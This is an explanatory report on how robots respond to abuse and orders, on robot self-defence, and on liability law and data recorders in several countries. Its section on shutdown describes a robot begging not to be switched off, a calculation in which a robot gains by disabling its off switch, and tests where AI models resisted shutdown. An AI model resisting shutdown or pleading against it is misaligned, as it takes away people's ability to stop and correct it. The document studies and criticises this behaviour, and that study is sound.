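| Said afterwards that they had intervened | 17 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

These two results point in opposite directions. People may have felt freer to move a robot that seemed to have no part in the test. They may also have been more likely to consider setting the robot upright an intervention when it had to be upright to do its job. Of the 21 people who said they had not intervened, 19 had set the robot upright. Neither result shows that robots get more help overall when they react to people's successes and failures.

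Shutting down affected people's feelings most. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 when the robot shut down, compared with 5.13 when it reacted emotionally and 5.06 when it did nothing. The shutdown also distressed them more than the emotional reaction did. The robot's angry noises irritated some people, and five participants mentioned the annoying robot when explaining their actions.

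Tan and colleagues conclude that shutting down seemed the most effective way to motivate people to help. Their results don't fully support this, because the robot's response made no significant difference to how many people intervened. With only 16 people for each response, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. But a person who finds a scene upsetting may also walk away instead of helping.

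In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*, Joe Connolly, Viola Mocz and colleagues (2020) tested whether other robots could prompt people to help a mistreated robot. Each of the 30 participants built structures from wooden blocks with three Cozmo robots and an actor. One of the robots made mistakes, and the actor called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. The robot looked sad and shut down for 10 seconds each time. In one condition the other two robots ignored this, and in the second they turned towards the mistreated robot and looked sad.

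Participants were more likely to step in when the other robots looked sad. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* reports that the researchers counted both strong interventions, such as saying "Don't do that" or physically interrupting the abuse, and weak ones, such as touching the robot to check that it was all right. The sad robots did not make participants report more empathy for the victim or perceive more abuse. They may have made it easier to object, because the participant was no longer the only one in the group who seemed to mind.

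Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation. In the sad condition, the actor also pointed out that the other robots looked sad for the victim. A remark like that from a person draws attention to the abuse, and it may have made the actor seem more open to criticism. An experiment in which he kept quiet would show how much of the effect came from the robots alone.

The 2020 experiment also can't show that shutting down works, because the abused robot shut down in both conditions. Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both studies, nevertheless told IEEE Spectrum that the strategy was effective in that experiment.

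The reasons people gave for not intervening are probably a better guide to how bystanders would behave on the street than the rates of help. In the 2020 experiment, five people said they felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the actor, and six thought help was unnecessary because the robots had no feelings or would not break. In the 2018 experiment, some thought that how a stranger treats an object is his own business. The actor was not dangerous, and the participant only had to reach across a table. A passer-by who sees three men slamming a delivery robot onto the ground has much better reasons not to intervene, and a robot should not encourage a teenager to confront them.

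Bystanders can also join in the abuse. A study led by Taeshik Gong found that their reactions depend on how humanlike the robot looks and how important being moral is to their sense of self. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that expressive eyes, an emotive voice or gestures that suggest personality made people more likely to empathise and less likely to copy the mistreatment. A robot's mistakes can encourage mistreatment. In a pilot for the 2020 experiment, the abused Cozmo knocked down a structure that the participant had helped to build, and one participant then mildly mistreated a robot too.

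Expressive eyes may not be essential, however. In Yang and colleagues' video experiment, some people who watched the spider-like robot lose its legs felt sorry for it, although it had no face and they considered their reaction irrational.

### Answering insults

Insults don't damage the robot, so it has more time to choose a reply. Early voice assistants mostly deflected them. Apple's Siri used to answer one sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could". UNESCO used that reply as the title of a 2019 report, which criticised assistants with female voices for responding submissively to abuse. Such a joke has no consequences for abusers and may encourage them to try again.

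In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser asked members of the public to rate different replies to abuse. Polite refusal consistently scored well, while ratings of other strategies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The raters only read the conversations, so their ratings show which replies seem appropriate but not which ones make an abusive user stop.

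In *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020), Hyojin Chin and colleagues had 98 people insult, threaten or swear at three voice agents. One avoided the subject, one replied with empathy and one retaliated. People felt guiltier and less angry after abusing the empathetic agent than after abusing either of the others. The researchers chose these emotions because psychologists had linked more guilt and less anger to less aggression, but they did not measure whether people became less abusive.

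Luo, Liu and colleagues address that question more directly in *Please Be Nice*. They simulated encounters in which people bullied a robot more and more severely, and varied how the robot responded. Empathetic replies quickly reduced people's tendency to bully it. This agrees with Chin's result and suggests that a reply like "You sound frustrated. What went wrong?" is a better first attempt than a rebuke. An angry customer can answer the question instead of swearing. The reply is less likely to help with a teenager who is swearing at the robot to amuse friends, and a simulation can't easily reproduce the friends' influence.

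A robot with a female voice that answers every obscenity with sympathy could repeat the fault that UNESCO objected to. A designer could avoid this by having the robot acknowledge the person's frustration once, say that it will not respond to abuse, and then talk only about the task.

Software can also end the conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, do this in its chat app in extreme cases of persistent abuse. The model is supposed to do so only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, and not when the user might harm themselves or someone else. Once the model ends a conversation, the user can no longer write in it but can start a new one immediately.

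Anthropic introduced this mainly as a precaution in case its models have interests of their own, not to improve people's manners. It looks like a weak deterrent, since a user can start a new chat in a few seconds. Shelly's seven-second retreat was short enough for children to enjoy it. A longer suspension would inconvenience the user more, but it would also punish people whom the model had misjudged. Anthropic's later ban on extreme cruelty towards its models applies to the user directly and doesn't depend on what the software does in one conversation.

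The idea is easier to apply to a robot than the app's design is. A hotel robot could stop chatting with a guest who keeps insulting it and still carry the luggage upstairs. A robot that stops chatting should still listen for calls for help, because someone shouting abuse at a care robot may be confused, in pain or lying on the floor.

### Choosing between the responses

The table compares the responses by the best evidence for each. "Field" means a place where members of the public met the robot.

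| Response | Effect | Setting | Main side effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving towards adults | Less abuse | Field, mostly children | Interrupts the task and avoids innocent people |
| Withdrawing for 14 seconds | Less abuse | Field, children | Stops the robot |
| Requests and warning sounds | Little | Field, mostly children | Can turn abuse into a game |
| Furious anger | Fewer obstructions, but no clear change in total time | Laboratory, 23 children | Frightens people |
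| Simulated pain | More guilt and more reluctance to shake the robot | Laboratory | Deceives people, and companies can exploit it |
| Shutting down in front of others | More distress, but no clear rise in help | Laboratory, 48 adults | Stops the robot |
| Sadness from other robots | More help | Laboratory, 30 participants | Needs several robots and may draw people into a confrontation |
| Empathetic replies | More guilt, less anger and less bullying | Laboratory and simulation | Can seem submissive |

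The two responses with the best evidence from the field both take away what the abuser was enjoying. The evidence against requests fits this too. A designer who knows nothing else about a site could reasonably start with a robot that becomes less interesting when people mistreat it. The long-term effect is unknown. Children who meet the same robot every day might learn to leave it alone, or they might learn how hard they can hit it before it hides.

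The right choice also depends on what the robot is for. A robot in a nursery can stop playing, because playing is its job and a teacher is there to explain why it stopped. Whimpering would not suit a security robot. A hospital robot carrying medicines would do better to alert staff and keep moving if the way is clear, rather than freeze or wander off.

Some of the cheapest measures don't involve the robot's behaviour. Gong recommends signs, explanations for customers and scripts for staff that make clear how people should treat a service robot, according to CX Today's *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture*. Vázquez advises companies to assume that people will mistreat robots in public, and to build robots that stay safe when it happens. Preventing a robot from falling on a child who pushes it is more important than discouraging the push.

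The most useful finding for delivery robots, which can't get up after a fall, may be that 45 of the 48 participants in Tan's experiment set Cozmo upright. Many did so because they wanted the robot to work, to avoid damage, or to have things in order, rather than out of sympathy. A delivery robot doesn't need a sad face to get help from such people. If it is light enough to lift, a label asking passers-by to stand it up might be enough. But this only helps after an attack, and the next person may kick the robot over again.

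## What should a robot do when its own protection conflicts with people's interests?

A robot should protect itself only in ways that don't injure people or discourage them from switching it off. It can refuse a pointless order that would wreck it, roll away from an attacker or call its owner, but it shouldn't hit back or plead with someone trying to switch it off. The hardest part is recognizing an attacker, because software can easily mistake a playing child or a frightened pedestrian for one.

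### Refusing an order

Because Asimov ranked obedience above self-preservation, anyone could destroy one of his robots with an order. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz gave a robot reasons to refuse orders. It accepts an instruction only if it knows how to do the task, can physically do it and has nothing more urgent to do. The speaker must also have the authority to ask, and the action must not break an ethical or social rule.

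Suppose a teenager tells a delivery robot to drive into traffic, and an engineer from the company that owns the robot later gives it two orders.

| Condition | Teenager: "Drive into the traffic" | Engineer: "Drive into the traffic" | Engineer: "Drive down those steps" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows how | Met | Met | Met |
| Physically able | Met | Met | Met, though the fall may break it |
| Priority and timing | Not met, because it has a meal to deliver | Met, if the engineer has cancelled the delivery | Met, if the engineer has cancelled the delivery |
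| Speaker's authority | Not met | Met | Met |
| Permissible | Not met, because a driver could crash | Not met, because a driver could crash | Not met, unless the engineer removes the danger |

The authority condition rules out most orders from strangers, whatever they ask for. Briggs and Scheutz also distinguish supervisors, who can give ordinary orders, from administrators, who can give reserved ones. But an abusive owner has all the authority the robot checks for, so only the last condition can rule out their orders.

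Limits on what a robot is authorized to do can also keep it from helping someone. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues describe a care-home resident who asks a robot to help in their room when its job is to stay in the common area. They think the robot would be wrong to go. But a flat refusal could leave a sick person alone, so the robot should at least pass the request to staff.

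In the 2015 system, the robot adopts an action as its goal under this rule:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → X becomes a goal

If an action is unsafe, the robot may leave it undone. "Unsafe" means that the action could harm anyone, including the robot.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system with a Nao robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and explained why. It refused again when the person repeated the order, but walked after the person promised to catch it and gave the order once more. The promise worked because the safety rule allows exceptions, but a false promise would have worked too. A more cautious robot could check that the person's arms were out before walking.

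IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this reverses Asimov's Second and Third Laws. The reversal is only partial, since the person persuaded the robot to obey. The larger problem is that the rule treats damage to the robot and injury to a person as equal reasons to refuse. A robot following it could refuse to pull a child out of the road because a car might hit the robot.

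Briggs and colleagues suggest a better ranking in their rewrite of Asimov's "Runaround". In the original, a robot sent to fetch selenium circles the deposit endlessly because the order and its rule against damaging itself balance each other. In their version, the robot reports that vapours will probably damage it, an engineer replies that people may die without the selenium, and the robot goes. The objection is still useful, because the engineer might not have known about the vapours. If the engineer had wanted to ruin the robot, a refusal could have protected its owner and others who needed it.

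### Does a protest change what people do?

Briggs and Scheutz also tested whether people listen when a robot objects. Participants watched a Nao robot finish building a tower of red drink cans, then told it which towers to knock down. It knocked down the other colours when asked. If someone chose the red tower, the robot protested, and if they persisted, it showed signs of distress. It obeyed after three repeated requests.

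Between about a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot gave in. That is a considerable effect given that only a pile of cans was at stake, but the protest did not stop the others, even though they had no grievance against the robot. A person was secretly controlling the Nao, so these experiments show how people react to a protest, not whether a robot can recognise an order it should protest against.

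The effect appeared whether or not the protesting robot had built the tower, and whether it protested in speech or in text. In initial results, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, 2014) found that a humanoid appearance made no significant difference either, so a delivery robot may not need a face to protest effectively.

How a robot words a refusal can affect how much people like it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues showed 58 American adults videos in which someone playing the board game Battleship asked a humanoid robot called Pepper for a hint, or asked it to check another person's wallet for money. Pepper either asked whether the person should be making such a request or told them the request was wrong. Viewers found the rebuke far too harsh a response to the hint request and liked the robot less for it. They found the question a little too soft a response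 to the wallet request, but liked the robot about as much as before.

A robot that can't judge how serious a request is should therefore start with a mild reply. But the viewers were rating other people's conversations, so the study doesn't show which reply would stop anyone from going into the wallet. A mild reply must also be clear. Briggs and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a robot can be a bad influence if it only asks for clarification of an improper request, for example by asking which window to break.

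### Begging to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested a more extreme protest. Each of 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week together and playing a game with questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some people and kept strictly to the task with others. A voice from a loudspeaker then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

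| Result | Robot begged | Robot stayed silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 43 | 42 |
| Left the robot on | 13 (30%) | 1 (2%) |
| Average hesitation before trying to switch it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike suddenly begged to be left on. Delays in that group varied so much that a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

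People with strongly negative attitudes towards robots hesitated for about as long whether or not the robot pleaded. Like other displays of distress, begging seems to work best on the people who are least likely to harm a robot.

Nothing bad would have happened if the participants had left the robot running. Many real dangers aren't obvious, such as a robot leaving oil heating for too long, and a plea could delay a person who is already unsure. Someone who sees a robot crushing a child's hand probably won't stop to consider the robot's feelings. The switch also caused delays. Of the 71 people who tried to turn the Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 participants needed help from the experimenter.

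### Objecting to damage but accepting the switch

An emergency stop is for situations that the robot's software gets wrong. If the same software decides when the robot begs not to be stopped, a faulty robot could beg just when somebody most needs to stop it.

A designer might want to give the robot its own reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explored this in 2017 with a mathematical model called the Off-Switch Game. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises their work as showing that a machine's uncertainty about its objective can affect its incentive to let people interrupt it.

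Suppose a robot calculates a 60% chance that its owner wants a task done, in which case doing it is worth 10, and a 40% chance that the task is harmful, in which case doing it is worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Letting an owner who knows the answer stop it: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. But suppose vandals press the switch half the time, regardless of what the robot is doing. Leaving it alone is then worth only half of 2, or 1, so the robot would do better to disable it. A robot that people often abuse would therefore have the weakest reason to let anyone stop it, so whether a robot accepts being stopped shouldn't depend on such a calculation.

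Instructing a robot's AI model to accept shutdown helps, but it isn't enough. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a software test in which AI models had resisted shutdown. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted in a misguided attempt to finish its task, and stopped resisting when the prompt said that shutdown took priority. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials, and that explicit instructions reduced this behaviour in simulation but didn't eliminate it. The stop control should therefore use separate hardware that the model can't alter, although a walking humanoid still needs its balancing software to stop without falling.

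A robot can object to damage and still accept being stopped if its designers treat the two differently. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), which concerns AI models, counts pleading, bargaining, delaying and trying to make people feel guilty as resistance to shutdown, and acknowledging the decision or helping with a handover as acceptance. By this definition, the Nao that begged was resisting. A robot that warns "I am holding a hot pan" gives the person information they need, which is compatible with accepting shutdown as long as the robot still stops if they press the switch.

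The five conditions for accepting an order shouldn't apply to a command to stop. Otherwise a robot could refuse to stop for a stranger who has no authority over it, even with its wheel on the stranger's foot. *Robots' Code of Conduct Must Be Coded by Design*, an opinion piece from Anguk Law Offices in Seoul, compares a good robot to a chauffeur who refuses dangerous orders, and calls for human override to be as basic to robots as brakes are to cars. The two ideas are compatible, because a chauffeur can refuse to speed and still pull over when asked.

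However, thieves and vandals can press the switch too. A designer can limit the damage by keeping the cargo locked and the location signal on after a stop, and by letting only authorised people restart the robot.

### Using force

A robot that can't get away might push an attacker, block their path or hold them. This is hard to justify when only the robot is in danger. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, explain that a robot is property under American law and has no right to preserve itself. A person may use proportionate force if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent. Destroying a robot can be proportionate even when the threat is fairly small.

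A person's belief that a robot threatens them can justify self-defence if it is reasonable, even if it is mistaken. Zhu and colleagues imagine a tired person walking home at night with a robot rolling quietly behind them at a polite distance. The person thinks something is stalking them, and when the robot speeds up to overtake, they may be entitled to hit it. If the robot hit back, it would injure someone who had done nothing wrong.

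People can often show each other that a fight is over. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man who had kicked somebody regained his right to self-defence by stepping back. Robots have no movement that people understand so reliably, and copying human manners may not help. In one study that Zhu and colleagues cite, people had more trust in robots that approached quickly but in humans who approached slowly. Zhu and colleagues want companies to announce that a person's physical safety always comes before the robot's. Zhu and colleagues are engineers applying general legal principles, and the details of the law differ between states.

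An owner could reply that people may use some force to protect their property, and that the robot is only doing this for them. But American law forbids using deadly force solely to protect property, according to *Property v. Property, Deadly Force*, a lawyer's blog post. Law students learn this rule through cases about spring guns, which are traps that shoot intruders. According to *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, by Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023), the legal scholar Joh rejects the comparison between robots and spring guns because robots will have some ability to tell a deadly threat from petty crime or an innocent mistake. Her argument depends on how well robots can do this.

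Cooney and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a robot uses force to protect a person in its care who can't safely escape. They leave out robots that defend only themselves, because people can repair or replace a robot. Police may arrive too late to stop an attack, and a human rescuer risks injury. In their survey, people in Japan and the United States accepted the idea of a robot defending someone this way, with some cultural differences. Earlier research they cite found fighting back less acceptable from a robot than from a human.

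The risks are serious, however. A robot could mistake a victim who is fighting back for the attacker, or use too much force with its hard metal parts. Somebody could stage an attack to make the robot hurt a rival. Cooney and colleagues list many things a robot could try before using force, including sounding a siren, calling the police, distracting the attacker and getting in the way.

Blocking is the easiest physical response to justify because the robot can take blows meant for the victim, but it becomes dangerous if the robot blocks the only exit. Restraint is much harder because the robot would have to hold a struggling person firmly without stopping their breathing, and recognise when to let go.

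Most proposals put human safety first because a broken robot is replaceable and its software may be wrong about who deserves force. The best argument for an exception is that a damaged robot can't protect anyone. In work by Sermanet and colleagues, a language model amended a self-defence rule to take this into account, but later removed the exception. A hospital robot under attack would rarely need such an exception because it can usually call another robot to bring the medicine.

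### Mistaking people for attackers

A classifier, the software that sorts what a robot's sensors detect into categories, can mistake many harmless people for attackers. A child playing tag runs at the robot and slaps it. A confused patient grips its arm and won't let go. A wheelchair user's footrest bumps it in a narrow corridor, and a deaf person doesn't respond to its audible warnings. A protester who stands in its way means to obstruct it but isn't assaulting it. *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) describes a 78-year-old who made a habit of standing in front of the machines.

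Cooney and colleagues cite the scholar Asaro's warning that robots using force would struggle with people who are mentally ill, deaf or blind, and with ordinary objects that can serve as weapons. A blind person tapping the robot with a cane presents both problems, because the cane could be used as a weapon.

Even a fairly accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 is abusive, and that the detector catches 90% of the abuse but also raises an alarm in 5% of harmless encounters. These are the results for 100,000 encounters:

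| Encounter | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. For every abusive encounter it catches, the detector wrongly flags about 55 harmless ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. On a corner where 1 encounter in 20 is abusive, almost half of the detector's alarms would be real even with the 5% false-alarm rate.

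A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1.8% to about 24%, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. The mistakes often wouldn't be independent, because a cane that looks like a weapon on camera may also set off the impact sensor.

A robot that pushed back at every alarm would therefore push someone in 4,995 harmless encounters. Moving aside barely affects a harmless person, so the robot can do that on weak evidence. It needs stronger evidence before sounding a siren, because the noise could frighten the confused patient into gripping harder.

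The robot should also limit the video it keeps. If it saved video after every alarm, its owner would collect thousands of clips of people who had done nothing wrong, many of them perhaps children or disabled people. The robot could instead hold the last few seconds temporarily and save them only if its sensors also detect damage. Staff could then delete the clip if they find no abuse.

A person should check each alarm before the robot reports it to the police, because more than 98% of the alarms would be false. Checking all 5,085 alarms at 30 seconds each would take about 42 hours, so a company would have a reason to skip the checks. The false-alarm rate could also average 5% overall but be much higher for wheelchair users. Designers should measure the rate separately for the people their software is most likely to misread, before an alarm can lead to police stopping one of them.

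## Who answers when a robot harms a person?

The company that made a robot is usually liable for an injury if the robot was defective, and whoever was running it is liable if they were careless. The robot itself isn't liable, because the law treats it as a thing, like any other machine. But a robot's behaviour can depend on several companies, and those companies usually hold the evidence of what went wrong.

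### What makes a standard enforceable

If a delivery robot's rule against crossing on red exists only in its software, the company can weaken the rule in an update without anyone outside the company noticing. To hold the company to the rule, a government needs a written requirement, a test, a record of what each robot did, and someone whom a court can order to pay or a regulator can order to take the robots off the street.

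An inspector can test a requirement only if it is worded as something measurable. The inspector can't measure respect for human dignity, but can send a robot across 1,000 junctions at night and count the mistakes. If there are none, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a fleet that met 100,000 red lights a day could run 300 of them. Records from robots already in use therefore matter at least as much as a test before sale.

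The public explanation for the collision in Tallinn came from Starship, the company that might have to pay. Starship said the software had misread the signal. That may well be right, but an injured bus passenger would want to check it against the robot's data.

Four jurisdictions had reached different points by December 2026:

| | Main rules | Check before sale or use | Records | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
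| China | Product law, with compulsory humanoid standards planned | Depends on the planned standards | A standard on data recording is planned | A ban on selling products that fail a compulsory standard |
| South Korea | Rules for outdoor mobile robots | Safety certification | Provisions on submitting data and on inspection | Loss of the certificate, fines, insurance claims |
| European Union | Machinery, liability and AI laws | Usually by the maker, sometimes by an outside body | Logs of safety decisions and software changes, from January 2027 | Recalls, fines, damages |
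| United States | General safety laws and state rules | None for most robots | Crash reports for driverless vehicles | Recalls, fines, damages |

### China: guidelines now, compulsory standards later

Two Chinese ministries published plans for robot ethics within three days of each other. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued guidelines for research and development on 30 November 2026. People's Daily reported that the guidelines are for researchers and research institutions to consult, so a breach presumably carries no penalty of its own.

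According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), a robot should carry an obvious marker identifying it as a robot, and must not imitate a person in a misleading way. Developers should make it possible for people to take over from the robot and to suspend or end what it is doing. When they design for children, older people or people with disabilities, they should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

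Xinhua's longer report in Chinese includes a more demanding rule. Developers of companion robots may not optimise them for longer use or stronger attachment, and must give users a way to end the relationship. This would apply to the robot that tells a lonely man it misses him, starting when the company decides what to train for, before he meets the robot. Compliance is hard to check because an inspector can't find a training goal by examining the finished robot, and a company could optimise for "satisfaction", knowing that attached customers report more of it.

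Under the guidelines, developers should also repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting, Science and Technology Daily reports. Li Tao of Nankai University told the newspaper that the guidelines make humans ultimately responsible and require records throughout development.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's plan for compulsory standards would have more force, because China's Standardization Law forbids anyone to make, sell or import a product that fails a compulsory standard. In a notice dated 2 December 2026, the ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December on proposals for nine such standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. These were proposals to write the standards, so the detailed clauses are still to come.

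Stan quotes the ministry's concern about "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds". According to Xinhua's summary, besides the switch for emotional features, the proposal includes continuous reminders that the machine is a robot, encrypted storage of biometric data and irreversible destruction of personal data when the owner scraps the robot. The user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand.

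That last rule has a gap if the final text keeps the word "user". In the Cologne case, the suspected users were the people police arrested, not the girl the robot allegedly grabbed. The standard should require consent from the person the robot touches.

Each robot would also have a unique identity code that nobody can alter. Xinhua reported in August that a draft guide to China's humanoid standards covers the definition of these codes, their coding rules and how to read them. A code helps trace a robot that someone has abandoned or driven away, but it doesn't identify who was controlling it. The Cologne police already had the robot, and would have needed a log of commands linked to user accounts to identify that person. The Chinese package includes a standard on data recording, according to AI Post, a Korean news site.

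AI Post expects the final standards in June 2028, after 18 months of work. It reports that the humanoid robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among the drafters. These companies know which requirements are technically possible, but they would also benefit from requirements that their current products already meet.

### South Korea: a certificate that the state can take away

South Korea has the clearest link between testing and permission to operate, but only for robots that travel outdoors. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources administers the intelligent robots act, which has separate articles on safety certification for these robots, revocation of the certificate and compulsory insurance. The scheme started in November 2023 and covers robots that weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km per hour. Traffic law treats certified robots as pedestrians, so they may use pavements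 but must obey pedestrian signals.

A company may worry more about the state revoking its certificate than about a fine, because it can't run its delivery service without one. With insurance, an injured pedestrian can receive money even if the operator is a small company with few assets. The act also contains a joint penalty provision, which in Korean law generally allows a court to punish a company along with the employee who broke the rule.

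None of this covers a robot that stays indoors. Someone injured by a household robot would rely mainly on ordinary product liability law. Korean courts can award up to three times the loss if the maker knew about a defect, did nothing, and the defect then caused serious injury or death. But the law defines a product as movable property, so a company that supplies only software may not count as a manufacturer.

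Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. The ethics principles that Korean ministries issued in August 2026 are not binding. The humanoid guideline in preparation could fill part of the gap if officials attach a test to it.

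### The European Union: three laws and four dates

The European Union has the most complete set of rules, though most of them had not taken effect by early December 2026.

| Law | What it adds | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements and logs for machines, including many robots | 20 January 2027 |
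| AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Risk management, records and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's two dates. Other parts of the Act already apply, including a ban on AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people and a requirement that companies make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That exception might cover a humanoid with a steel face but not one with silicone skin.

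The Machinery Regulation turns some ethical standards into engineering duties. A machine that changes its own behaviour through learning must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must record data on its safety decisions, and the company must keep those data for a year. The machine must also record changes to its safety software. For some learning systems that perform a safety function, the maker must use an outside assessor instead of certifying its own work.

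The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. To make this easier, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury. A clause in a safety standard can therefore affect a claim for damages years later if the law makes that clause mandatory.

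The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination or invasion of privacy alone isn't enough for a claim under it. A claim about the reception robot that asks only disabled visitors for identification would have to rely on equality and data protection laws.

### The United States: recalls, lawsuits and fifty sets of rules

No general federal law sets ethical standards for robots. Agencies instead apply older safety laws, depending on where the robot works. The workplace regulator has no robotics standard, but it can apply its rules on locking off power and every employer's general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. A company that learns of a serious danger in a household robot must report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours. The commission can seek a recall, but nobody has to approve the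 robot's safety before it goes on sale.

State laws partly settle who is responsible when a robot harms someone. Florida requires a pavement delivery robot to carry a marker with its own number and the operator's name and contact details, so a pedestrian who is knocked over can find out whom to call. The operator must also have at least $100,000 of liability insurance. Injury claims also go through state law, which has held makers strictly liable for defective products for decades. Many states still haven't settled whether software on its own counts as a product.

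Since January 2026, a company or person in California that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the injury or that somebody else shares the blame.

The San Francisco robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 shows how these powers work together. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver had hit the woman first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging, which its own software had caused. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise recalled its cars to change the software, later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty over its reports, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one.

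The recall addressed how the car responded after a crash, and the penalties addressed what Cruise had disclosed. Both depended on Cruise's own recording of the dragging.

### A flight recorder for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield, who built the consequence engine, and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Winfield, Jirotka and others later published a draft open standard for such a recorder in social robots.

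Imagine that a care-home robot takes tea to a resident and scalds her. The table gives an invented extract from its log.

| Time | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15:02:10 | Nurse's account: "Take tea to room 12" | Who gave the order? |
| 15:02:11 | Planning model version 4.1, rule file unchanged since delivery | Had anyone altered the software? |
| 15:04:30 | Cup at 83°C, model rates it safe to hand over | Did the robot have the information it needed? |
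| 15:04:32 | Resident's grip detected, confidence 91% | Did it misread the scene? |
| 15:04:33 | Gripper opens | What did it do? |
| 15:04:34 | Alarm sent to staff, answered after 6 minutes | Did the operator respond? |

The temperature sensor worked and the nurse's order was reasonable, so the fault may lie with the model that rated the cup as safe. The camera images from 15:04:32 might show that the resident had not really taken hold of the cup. The care home is responsible for the six minutes. Without the log, all three companies could blame one another, and the resident might remember only that the cup fell.

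If a robot runs on a foundation model, its recorder should keep the exact instructions and images the model received, as well as its answer. The explanation a model gives for its choice may not be the real cause. Rerunning the same version on the same inputs is more reliable, though it may take several hundred runs because models can give different answers to the same question. Somebody therefore has to keep a copy of that version, even after the supplier has withdrawn it.

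Ten log entries a second at one kilobyte each would take up about 0.9 gigabytes a day, and one compressed image a second might add another 9. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, since a year of those images would show nearly everything that happened in the resident's room. The robot could save images only after a fall, an impact or an alarm, much as it could with footage of suspected abuse. This would work for scalds and collisions but not for discrimination or emotional manipulation, which set off no sensor and may become visible only over months. For those harms, a text record of the robot's decisions would be more useful than video.

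Investigators also need permission to read the robot's data recorder. Flight recorders work partly because an independent body reads them, and international rules make its job preventing further accidents rather than assigning blame. Most places have no such body for household robots. The manufacturer can usually read the data, but a person injured by the robot has to request access.

The EU's Machinery Regulation provides for its one-year log so that national authorities can check whether a machine complies. An injured person would have to ask a court for the log under the EU's liability directive, which generally allows three years to bring a claim. Someone who waits 18 months to see whether an injury heals could find that the company has lawfully deleted the log. An early letter asking the company to preserve the data would help, but many people won't know to send one.

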